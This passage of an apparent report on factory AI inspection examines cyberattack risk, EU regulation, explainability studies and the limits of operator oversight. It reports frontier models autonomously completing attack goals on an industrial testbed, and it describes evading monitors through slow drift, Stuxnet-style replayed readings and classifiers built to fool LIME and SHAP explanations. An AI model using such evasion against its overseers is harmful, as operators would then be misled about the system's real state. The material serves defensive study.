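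A detection rate is of little use without a false-alarm rate. Suppose one print in 10,000 is altered and the sound monitor wrongly flags 1% of normal prints. It would raise about 130 false alarms for each alteration it found, and the staff would probably soon ignore it. Sound can also help an attacker. Belikovetsky and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reconstructed an object's shape from the printer's sounds, identifying the axis of movement correctly 78.35% of the time. An intruder who gained access to the integrity monitor's microphone could therefore compromise confidentiality.

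Avižienis and colleagues define the "coverage" of a protective technique as the probability that it works when the fault in question has occurred. They warn that coverage can fall short because actual faults differ from those the designers assumed. This is a greater problem for attacks than for wear, because an attacker can study the checks and choose an alteration that they miss. The 77.45% figure applies only to the alterations that the researchers tried, and an attacker may well choose others.

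### The threat in late 2026

Attacks on industrial controllers already have physical effects. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in the six months to October, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days.

Attackers have also begun to use AI to write their tools. In August, the NSA (2026) warned that unidentified groups were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens PLCs in critical manufacturing and other sectors in the United States. Paganini (2026), in *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*, notes that the warning covers every generation of the product line, including safety controllers. According to Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated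 tools in attacks*, the agencies that issued the warning said that AI had dramatically reduced the time and expertise needed to write such scripts. They thought the groups were probably preparing for later disruption.

The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. So far, the evidence that AI makes attacks on controllers easier to prepare is stronger than the evidence that these groups have used it to cause damage.

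Laboratory tests give some idea of how AI models can help attack industrial systems. In September, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covered research in which Anthropic's Claude helped develop attack strategies against PLCs. In October, the consultancy Booz Allen published a more ambitious test. Pogorelec reports that the company had frontier models attack an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robot arm. The models received the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents or code. They achieved all eight objectives, the last of which involved taking control of the arm and moving it. In one run, a model was acting among the control systems just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer defences. The rules required a person to approve any physical action in advance.

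Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and chose the objectives itself. The models also relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' ordinary communication protocols, so the test is weaker evidence about plants that have changed their passwords and restricted who can send commands. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models, but the models often found another route. The result is still worrying because many real factories also have default passwords. Pogorelec writes that the models used techniques available to a skilled engineer but completed in a single run work that would take several specialists days.

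That speed affects which protections are worthwhile. In the inspection cell, the alarm based on reject counts takes 13 hours on average to reveal an altered classifier. It would limit the number of bad parts shipped, but could not stop an intruder who needed 16 minutes to reach the controllers. Signatures and physical switches work without a person having to notice a problem first. AI may also strengthen the defence. Experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said it gives security teams new ways to protect systems that were previously hard to secure.

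These reports concern controllers, networks and operators' screens rather than poisoned or altered machine-learning components. An intruder who has reached the controllers has little need to tamper with those components, because he can order the robot to stay still whatever the classifier outputs.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation from 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It covers most industrial controllers, cameras and robots sold in the EU, and its duties fall mainly on manufacturers.

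Manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks and deliver it with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. The remote maintenance account in the earlier example, which still had its factory password, would be hard to justify under this rule. Products must also protect data, commands, programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised, and report corruption. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter.

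The Act takes effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining requirements, including secure design and support |

The reporting duty already applies. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for a severe incident that affects the product's security, a month after the fuller notification.

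The Act's reporting requirements also cover products sold before its main requirements apply. Its design requirements cover those products only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Controllers often run for decades, so many factories will depend on equipment outside the design requirements well into the 2040s. The Act also does not cover a classifier that a factory builds for its own use and never places on the market.

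Its integrity requirement uses the narrower, security sense of the word and concerns changes that the user has not authorised. It would not cover an authorised technician who loads last year's classifier by mistake. The Machinery Regulation is broader. It requires manufacturers to protect software and data that are critical to a machine's compliance with safety requirements against both accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate changes to that software. In the inspection cell, this would cover the safety controller's program but probably not the classifier, because the classifier does not protect anyone near the machine.

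## Transparency and what it takes for operators to understand a system

A system is transparent if it provides information about how it works and what state it is in. It is intelligible to a particular person to the degree that they can use that information to predict what the system will do, judge whether it is right, and act. Adding a screen can make a factory system more transparent, but managers have to test the people who use the screen to find out whether it made the system more intelligible.

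### Definitions from NIST and ISO

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines transparency as how much people can find out about an AI system they interact with and its outputs. In NIST's account, transparency covers what happened in the system, explainability covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it did so and what the decision means to the user.

In the inspection cell, a log entry recording that the classifier rejected a part at 10:32, with its defect score, provides transparency. A description of how the network turns an image into a score provides explainability. A note that the part has a crack-like line near the rim, where the customer will bolt it down, provides interpretability. The boundary between how a system reached a decision and why is not sharp, and many writers use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably.

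In the technical specification TS 6254, ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledges this inconsistency and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term. It defines explainability as a property "that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for" a system's behaviour. By this definition, the same screen could make the cell explainable to an engineer but not to an operator in her first week. The ISO term is therefore close to intelligibility, but it treats explainability as a property of the system alone, while intelligibility also depends on the person.

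Some definitions of transparency also include understanding. A workshop run by the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, proposed that the ISO drafters define transparency as the availability of "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information". This definition makes it hard to describe a system as transparent but unintelligible.

Both standards bodies agree that different people need different information. NIST advises developers to tailor descriptions to the user's role, knowledge and skill. According to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792* (2025), the international standard on AI transparency likewise relates information to stakeholders' needs. Three people who work with the inspection cell might need the following:

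| Person | Decision | Useful information | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to stop the cell or call for help | A warning that something is wrong, with an instruction | Seconds |
| Maintenance engineer | What to repair or retrain | Picture brightness and defect scores over several weeks | Hours |
| Quality inspector | Whether a rejected part is really defective | The position of the suspected defect, beside a picture of a good part | About a minute |

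When the lamp dims, the engineer's chart would show a slow fall in brightness that the operator could not see in any single picture. The operator could act correctly without the chart or any knowledge of neural networks if she got a message that the pictures are too dark and she should call maintenance.

### Four ways to explain a rejected part

An explanation is an account of why a learned component gave a particular output. Suppose the cell's classifier gives each part a defect score from 0 to 1 and rejects any part that scores above 0.5. One part scores 0.80, and the quality inspector wants to know why.

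A heat map colours the areas of the picture that most affected the score. To make one, the software can cover a small square of the picture with plain grey, run the classifier again, record how far the score falls, and repeat this for every square. If covering a square near the rim lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.15, that square turns bright red. A grid of 20 by 20 squares needs 400 extra runs, so keeping up with the belt would allow only 9 milliseconds per run. Faster methods use values from inside the network. Others compare the picture with normal parts and colour the differences.

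A heat map shows where a suspected defect is but not what it is. The highlighted area could contain a crack, a harmless scratch or a reflection, so the inspector still has to look.

Feature contributions are more useful when a model's inputs have names, such as temperature or pressure. The usual method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a payout fairly among players who had earned it together. For a model with n features, the contribution of feature i is:

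φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of features that does not include i, including the empty group. The value v(S) is the model's average score when the features in S have this part's values and the others vary as they do in ordinary parts. The second bracket is the change in this average score when feature i is added to S. The first bracket weights the groups so that every order of adding the features counts equally.

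Suppose a simpler model scores parts on two measurements, the length of the longest dark line and the roughness of the surface.

| Measurements taken from this part | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Line length only | 0.50 |
| Roughness only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Line length raises the score by 0.40 if the software adds it first and by 0.60 if it adds it after roughness, so its contribution is the average, 0.50. Roughness raises the score by 0.10 if added first and by 0.30 if added after line length, an average of 0.20. The two contributions add up to 0.70, the difference between this part's score and the score of an average part.

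With 20 features there are more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the result. The contributions also describe the model's behaviour, not the condition of the metal, so if a dirty lens makes a sound part look rough and lined, both contributions will be high.

A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the verdict. For example, the classifier would have passed the part if the dark line had been shorter than 2 millimetres. If the customer accepts lines of up to 3 millimetres, the inspector knows that the classifier is too strict. The classifier might also have passed the same part if the picture had been 5% brighter, which would give the engineer a reason to check the lamp. Most verdicts have many counterfactuals, so a designer has to choose which to display. Some would also help a person trying to get a cracked part past the camera.

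Finally, the cell could show how uncertain the classifier is. A score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of a defect only if the classifier is calibrated, which means that about 80% of the parts with that score turn out to be defective. Calibrated scores would let the cell send doubtful parts to the operator. If it sent 20 an hour, the operator would have three minutes for each instead of 3.6 seconds.

This arrangement works only if the classifier is uncertain about the parts it gets wrong. It may give a very low defect score to a kind of crack missing from its training images. Calibration can also fail as conditions drift, so an uncertainty estimate that was accurate may be misleading a few months later.

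### Measuring explanations and understanding

Engineers can measure some qualities of an explanation without involving users. One is fidelity, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model does. To test a heat map, an engineer can cover the red area and check that the model's score falls further than it does when she covers a random area of the same size. Several popular methods failed a simple test in 2018, when Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained networks with random ones and got much the same maps. The maps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects in the picture, regardless of what the network had learned.

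A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it, so researchers also test people, for example by asking them to predict the model's output for new cases. The cell's classifier is right about 99.5% of parts, so an inspector who could recognise every defect but knew nothing about the classifier would correctly predict 99.5% of its verdicts. The test therefore has to include many parts that the classifier gets wrong, because only those show whether the inspector understands the classifier or just the parts.

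Other tests record how accurately and quickly people make decisions. Researchers often measure workload with a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, in which people rate aspects of the task including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Workload matters because a display that helps during a half-hour test may exhaust someone over a whole shift.

An operator can have high overall accuracy without catching any of the classifier's mistakes. One who approved every verdict without looking would be 99.5% accurate. Researchers therefore measure appropriate reliance with two rates: the share of right advice a person accepts and the share of wrong advice they reject. The operator who approves everything scores 100% on the first and zero on the second.

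### Heat maps at a Siemens factory

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) measured both rates among factory workers. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, using a copy of a real inspection job. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 pictures of printed circuit boards, 28 of which showed boards with missing, wrong or faulty components.

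Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of suspected defects. Of the 56 participants, six ran out of time and two approved every board. The remaining 48 had an average of nearly 14 years' work experience.

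| Measure | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects detected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right advice accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong advice rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Average time per picture | 5.01 seconds | 4.88 seconds | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of good boards a worker approved and defective boards she rejected. The heat maps raised it by 7.7 percentage points, and the difference in time was small enough to be due to chance. With only 48 workers, the size of the gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 3 to 12 points).

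The published rates imply that the AI alone made five mistakes in the 200 pictures: two missed defects and three false alarms. Workers who saw only the score made about 13 mistakes each, so they would have done better to accept the AI's verdict every time. Workers with heat maps made about three each. Nearly all the improvement came from workers no longer overruling the AI when it was right.

The evidence about wrong advice is more limited because it comes from only five pictures, the same ones for every worker. The percentages correspond to workers accepting 4 of 130 wrong verdicts with heat maps and 15 of 110 without them. That is a clear difference in this experiment, but other mistakes might have been harder to spot.

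The factory might also catch more defects by rejecting every board that either the worker or the AI classified as defective. Workers with heat maps still missed 7% of defects, but the AI had given nearly all of those boards a score below 90. Under this rule, at most 4 of the 728 defective boards shown to this group would have passed, with roughly four false alarms per 172 good boards. However, workers might look less carefully if they knew that the AI could reject a board without them.

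Senoner and colleagues argue that heat maps let experts check the AI's output against their own knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the maps showed people where to look. The results somewhat favour this explanation, because heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points among online workers who were not experts, nearly as much as among factory workers. Heat maps may therefore help workers find defects, such as an empty socket under a red spot, without helping them predict when the AI will fail.

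Defects appeared in 14% of the pictures, more than the workers would normally see in production. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so detection rates on a real line could be lower for both groups. The comparison between the groups is less affected because everyone saw the same pictures.

At the Siemens workers' speed, one operator would need about 81 minutes to review the 1,000 parts that pass through the inspection cell each hour, so she could not review them all. Reviewing only the 15 or so rejects would take her little more than a minute. She would recover most of the good parts among them but would not catch any missed defects, which are the more serious mistakes. Explanations can also slow people down. The hints in the shaver experiment by Rožanec and colleagues made labelling more precise but added 30% to the time.

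### Shapley values in a semiconductor factory

Engineers can also use explanations to improve a process, and they have weeks to check the result. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) trained a model to relate production settings to quality at a maker of high-power semiconductors. They used Shapley values to rank the process steps by importance, so that the manufacturer could decide which to improve first.

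The team then tested the chosen improvements in production. The paper reports that yield loss, the share of output lost to defects, fell by 21.7% compared with the sample average. The ETH Board's *Improving quality through artificial intelligence* reports a larger drop for the work at Hitachi Energy's factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland, where one experiment cut the number of defective products by over 50%. The two figures probably use different baselines, and the lower one is safer to rely on.

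Shapley values can give a high rank to a process step that only varies along with the real cause of a problem. An engineer who adjusts that step will soon see that the yield has not improved, so the ranking does not have to be right for the method to be safe. But an operator who accepts a misleading explanation of why one part was rejected usually gets no such correction, because the part is gone.

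### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

The workers in Zug rejected more wrong advice when they had heat maps, but radiologists rejected less. Senoner and colleagues gave 113 radiologists in the United States 50 chest X-rays each, seven of which showed lung lesions, and again added heat maps to the AI score for a random group. With heat maps, balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.8%, and the share of right advice that the radiologists accepted rose from 72.4% to 82.1%. But they rejected only 50.8% of the wrong advice with heat maps, compared with 57.7% without.

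The heat maps seem to have made the radiologists more willing to accept the AI's output whether or not it was right. Their accuracy improved because the AI was usually right. The same change in behaviour would do harm if the AI deteriorated, as the inspection cell's classifier does when the lamp dims.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive and answering law-school admission test questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, and did not make their answers more accurate than advice alone did. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians the output of a deliberately biased diagnostic model, which lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps that exposed the bias reduced the loss only to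 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Senoner and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which explanations from a sound model added only 1.5 points. They suggest that the clinicians who took part may have lost trust because they also saw biased explanations. That could explain the small benefit when the model was sound, but not why the clinicians failed to notice what the maps showed when the model was biased.

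In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the maze was hard and they made its answer much easier to verify. When checking the answer took as much work as solving the maze, people had little reason to read the explanation.

This would explain the difference between the factory workers and the radiologists. Workers can quickly check a red spot on a circuit board against a picture of a faultless board, but a radiologist shown a red spot on an X-ray still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion. For the inspection cell, this suggests that a heat map will help with dents and missing features but much less with hairline cracks, which are hard to see even when the operator looks in the right place. The map is also useful only if it is genuine,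 and an intruder could falsify it.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of earlier studies of explainable AI (XAI). On average, people given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no AI support, in comparisons covering 4,589 participants. But they did only slightly better than people given AI advice alone, in comparisons covering 7,706 participants. The result at Siemens is therefore unusually good, and a factory should not expect to match it with a different task or a different kind of explanation.

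Explanations can also affect how people judge their own ability, an influence on their work with AI that von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) describe as overlooked. An inspector might, for example, conclude from a series of clear heat maps that the classifier is more accurate than she is, and stop checking the difficult parts that most need her attention. Accuracy figures would not reveal this until the classifier began to fail.

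Designers can reduce over-reliance by changing when people see the AI's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people accepted wrong advice less often when the design forced them to think first, for example by making them decide before seeing the AI's answer. Participants liked these designs least. Deciding first would be impractical for every part in the inspection cell, but an inspector could easily do it for a daily sample of 20.

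### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires some transparency and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it. In a factory, the deployer is normally the company, not the operator.

*Article 13* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. If the inspection cell's classifier were high-risk, its instructions would have to include its error rates and a warning that poor lighting raises them. The provider must supply information relevant to explaining outputs only "where applicable", so a system could comply without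 a heat map or any other explanation of individual outputs.

*Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, as appropriate, to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

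The Act does not specify how well people must be able to do any of this. Awareness is also a weak safeguard because an operator can know about automation bias and still approve a wrong verdict at the end of a long shift. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the uneven division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers, and the difficulty of enforcing a duty of awareness. An authority could more easily enforce a measured result, such as the share of deliberately wrong verdicts that trained operators reject in a test.

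Under Article 26, deployers who are employers must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the Act's product list to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, before the duties in these articles had begun to apply to machines.

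The Commission must add replacement requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. These must reflect Articles 13 and 14 but need not reflect Article 26, so the employer's duty to inform workers will not carry over automatically. EUROGIP observes that how effective the new arrangement is will depend on what the Commission writes. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation's existing rule on communicating actions and reasons to operators will apply to self-evolving machines.

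The duties in a factory therefore depend on what a learned component is for:

| Use of the learned component | Transparency and oversight duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring workers' performance, if high-risk | Directly under the AI Act | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk safety function in a machine | Under the Machinery Regulation, in requirements not yet written | By 2 August 2028 |
| Inspection with no safety role | No high-risk duties; general support for AI literacy | Already applies |

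The literacy duty in the last row requires providers and deployers to support their staff's knowledge of AI, taking into account the staff's experience and the context of use. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty, and the law now states that companies do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. Suitable training would satisfy the duty for the inspection cell, even if the operator still could not tell when the classifier was wrong.

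A classifier that inspects brake parts might have to meet stricter rules. The amended Act exempts quality control unrelated to safety, but it counts any system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component. A manufacturer would struggle to argue that missing a crack in a brake part poses no such danger.

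## What operators can understand and do during a cyberattack

The 2022 definition of trustworthiness requires inner workings that people can understand. Rožanec and colleagues want users to see a model's rationale so that they can judge its output before acting on it. That is a good reason in everyday production. Showing that understanding also helps during a cyberattack takes a longer argument:

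1. No automatic protection covers every anomalous event.
2. People have to deal with the events that remain.
3. People act rightly only if they know what state the system is in.
4. Transparency gives them that knowledge.

The claim about automatic protection is well supported. The claim about transparency is the weakest, because an intruder can falsify the information operators receive.

### What automatic protection misses

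Intrusion detection systems monitor a factory's network traffic or physical process for signs of an attack. Some look for known attacks, while others learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it. Researchers have reported detection rates above 99% for learned detectors. *A False Sense of Security* (2022) puts those rates in doubt. It tested existing detectors on attacks left out of their training, and they did not generalise well enough to catch them. A detector trained to recognise an intruder who raises the inspection cell's rejection threshold may therefore miss one who feeds the classifier old pictures.

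A detector trained only on normal operation needs no examples of attacks, but a patient attacker can evade it by staying within the range it classifies as normal. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes an attacker who probes the model to learn its limits, then moves the process from a safe state to a dangerous one in steps too small to flag. In the inspection cell, an intruder could raise the threshold slightly every day for a month.

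Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes a further weakness, examined by researchers at RWTH Aachen University, in detectors that model the physical process. These detectors have to convert continuous readings, such as the level in a tank, into a few discrete labels. If the label "normal" covers levels from 40% to 60%, the detector cannot pick up a fall from 58% to 42% because the label stays the same.

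Surveys suggest that people already fill some of the gaps in automated detection. The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, surveyed 696 industrial security professionals for a report published in November 2026. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack* (Hinton, 2026) says that dedicated detection platforms found 38% of the reported incidents, security tools at the edge of the office network found 31%, and human operators noticed 20%. The survey covers only incidents that somebody found, so it does not measure how many both software and people missed.

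### Events left to people

A fail-safe can act without a diagnosis, so an event that no detector recognises does not always need a person's judgment. The inspection cell's safety controller stops the robot when someone comes near, regardless of whether an attacker or a programming mistake set the arm in motion. The cell could also send every part to a holding bin whenever the classifier failed a scheduled test. Engineers can use such fail-safes to reduce the number of events that operators must judge, even if the system explains nothing to them.

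People still have to make some decisions, because a fail-safe protects only against dangers that its designers could anticipate and measure. Somebody also has to decide when to restart. Waiting too long is expensive, as Jaguar Land Rover's five-week stop showed, but restarting too soon may let the intruder continue.

Many companies do not prepare the plant staff who would have to respond to a cyberattack. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that security leaders require the office IT security team to attend 83% of their practice exercises for attacks on control systems, but require plant managers and frontline engineers and operators to attend only 58%. The response may also depend on a few experienced employees. In the main SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create a severe operational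 risk.

An attack may also go unnoticed for a while. Respondents detected only 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the previous two years. In many cases, then, the damage could continue for at least a day before anyone knew to respond.

### Normal readings during an attack

The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, attacked Siemens controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It is a clear counterexample to the claim that transparency lets operators know what state a system is in. According to a 2013 analysis by Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control systems, an early version closed valves around the centrifuges, which raised the pressure inside them. Before the attack, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it then replayed in a loop until the attack ended. The replay reached both the operators' screens and the controllers'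 own program, so the staff had no reason to react and the automatic protection was not triggered.

The screens displayed as much information as usual, but the readings were false. An operator who understood every number would have concluded that the centrifuges were working normally, and an extra chart or explanation would have drawn on the same false readings. Langner thought the attackers wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make the control systems seem beyond the engineers' understanding.

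If an intruder fed the inspection cell's classifier old pictures of good parts, the operator would see a sharp image, a low defect score and a heat map with no red areas. All three would be correct for the old picture, but the operator couldn't use them to judge the part on the belt.

### Explanations that blame the wrong sensor

Many researchers expect explanations to help operators respond to attacks. Subhash Lakshminarayana of the University of Warwick, quoted in Communications of the ACM, calls the lack of explanations a major barrier to using learned anomaly detectors in real systems. He thinks explainable AI could support decisions in power-grid control rooms. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) presents software that pairs each alarm with a likely cause, written by a language model, and with checks for the operator to make. The paper supports its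 claim of better usability with a qualitative analysis of the explanations, but a test of operators' decisions would be stronger evidence.

The most useful explanation of an alarm for an operator would often be the name of the device that the attacker has manipulated. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, measured how often software identifies the right device. They trained models to predict a plant's next readings from its recent ones and to raise an alarm when the total error was too large. The simplest method of explaining an alarm picks the device whose reading differs most from its prediction. They tested this and several more elaborate methods on 156 manipulations, 67 from real attacks on water systems built in Singapore and 89 from a simulated chemical plant.

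In an earlier test on ten attacks, the right device was among the top few in eight. In this larger test, the best-performing model for this purpose detected 103 attacks, and the simplest method ranked the right device first in 40 of them (39%). Every model left the right device out of the top ten in more than a quarter of the attacks it detected. The more complex methods, including one that uses Shapley values, did worse on average at the moment of the alarm.

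These errors occur partly because a manipulated device disturbs the rest of the plant. In one attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor caused a filtering stage to shut down. One model raised the alarm more than 100 seconds later, when many other readings had also become abnormal. An alarm in the first few seconds came too early, because most of the data the model used was still from before the attack.

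The elaborate methods became more accurate when Fung and colleagues gave them data that began exactly when the attack did, but nobody knows that time during a real attack. Combining several methods also helped. The methods worked about as well on attacks the models had missed as on those they detected, so they may be more useful to an investigator searching stored data the next day than to an operator in the first minute of an attack.

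Fung and colleagues also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate lists of suspect devices from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of five devices scored 4.14 if it omitted the manipulated one in 10% of attacks, but only 1.57 if it omitted it in half of them. A list of all 34 devices scored 2.43. Seven people are too few for precise figures, but their preference is sensible, because a short list that is often wrong leads technicians to the wrong equipment, while a full list always includes the manipulated device. The higher error rates in the survey were also the realistic ones, since they roughly matched one model's error rates on the water-treatment data.

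### Explanations that an attacker controls

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers designed to make two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, produce misleading explanations. Both methods create many altered copies of an input and record how the model's output changes. These copies tend to look unlike real data, so a second model can learn to recognise them. The classifiers used only race or gender to decide real cases, but switched to an irrelevant feature when they received an altered copy.

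The deception usually worked. When the classifier used one irrelevant feature, LIME ranked that feature as the most important in every test case from two datasets and in 91% of cases from a third. SHAP's explanations shifted importance away from race or gender in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. SHAP was harder to deceive when the classifier used two irrelevant features, but the deception still succeeded about 70% of the time.

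These data concerned criminal justice and credit, but factories could have the same weakness. Software can make a heat map by covering areas of a picture with plain grey squares, which real parts do not have. An intruder could therefore install a classifier that passes parts with certain cracks in production but sends any picture with a grey square to the original classifier. An engineer who used the heat map to see what the installed classifier responds to would in effect be studying the original.

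The attack requires replacing the model, which a signature check might prevent. However, Slack and colleagues cite work in which Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and others changed heat maps at will by altering the picture too slightly for people to notice. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a useful defence for LIME and SHAP, but it addresses one known attack, and attackers can look for others.

### Independent measurements

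Operators can learn the state of a system under attack if they have a source of information that the intruder does not control. A mechanical pressure gauge at Natanz, with no connection to the controllers, would have shown the rising pressure. A later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the rotors, and Langner thought experienced staff could have heard the difference if they had taken off their protective headsets.

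The operator of the inspection cell could use several such sources:

- a separate light sensor above the belt, with its own display and no network connection
- a tray of parts with known defects, with the right answers written on the tray and not stored on the network
- a hand inspection of a few parts that the classifier has passed, using a dye that seeps into cracks and makes them visible

The light sensor would reveal a dim lamp but not an altered classifier. The tray would probably reveal both, unless the intruder had altered the classifier to judge those particular parts correctly. Hand inspection is the hardest to evade, but few of the passed parts are defective, so a small sample would reveal only a large increase in missed defects.

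The measurement must also be independent in practice. A second sensor adds little if its reading reaches the operator through the same controller, because an intruder who has taken over that controller can falsify both readings. A second screen also adds little if it displays the same stored data.

Transparency is useful in an attack mainly when people can check what the system reports. If the screen shows a lamp at full brightness and a hand-held meter measures 60% of that, the operator learns that the lamp is dim and that the screen is wrong, so other values on it may be wrong too. She needs both readings to discover the discrepancy.

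### One real alarm in 200

Even an accurate detector can leave the operator with little idea whether an attack is under way. Suppose a detector checks the inspection cell every hour. It catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 2% of normal hours. One hour in 10,000 contains an attack.

| In 10,000 hours | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with an attack | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
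| Normal hours | 199.98 | 9,799.02 | 9,999 |
| All hours | 200.97 | 9,799.03 | 10,000 |

About one alarm in 200 is real (0.99/200.97). In a cell that runs day and night, the staff would receive an alarm every two days and a real one about once in 14 months. An operator who ignored every alarm would be right 99.5% of the time, and she would learn from experience to do so. Three of the seven practitioners whom Fung and colleagues surveyed complained that false alarms led to "wild goose chases".

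A better detection rate would barely help, because the detector already catches nearly every attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.01%. If the authorities warned that attackers were targeting the cell's model of controller, and the chance of an attack in any given hour rose to 1 in 100, a third of the alarms would be real even at the current false-alarm rate. Operators should therefore respond differently to the same alarm in a week with such a warning.

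*Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* describes an operator who must either ignore an unexplained alarm or trust it and order a costly emergency shutdown. If each shutdown lasted four hours, shutting down for all 200 alarms in 10,000 hours would stop the cell for about 800 hours. But the operator can often run a quick check instead. A tray of ten known parts passes the camera in 36 seconds, so testing after all 200 alarms would take about two hours.

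A classifier altered to miss 40% of defects, as in the earlier example, would fail the test 95% of the time, while the unaltered classifier would fail about one time in 60. If the classifier fails the test after an alarm, the chance of an attack rises from one in 200 to between one in four and one in five. If it also fails on a second tray with different parts, the chance rises to nearly 95%.

### Telling an attack from drift or a breakdown

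Those figures assume that the cell is either under attack or in good order. In practice a dim lamp or a displaced camera would also make it fail the test. To separate these causes, someone would have to compare several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Drift: the lamp dims with age | Breakdown: a forklift knocks the camera | Attack: an intruder alters the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and position of pictures over several weeks | Slow change | Sudden change | No change |
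| Trays of known parts | Gradually more misses, faint defects first | Sudden increase in misses | Sudden increase, unless the intruder prepared for those parts |
| Classifier file compared with an offline copy | Identical | Identical | Different |
| Record of logins and changes | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual | An unexplained entry or a gap |

The operator can run the trays herself and may be able to see the brightness chart. An engineer has to compare the files and check the login record, which requires the right access and perhaps an hour. A single explanation screen would suit neither of them well.

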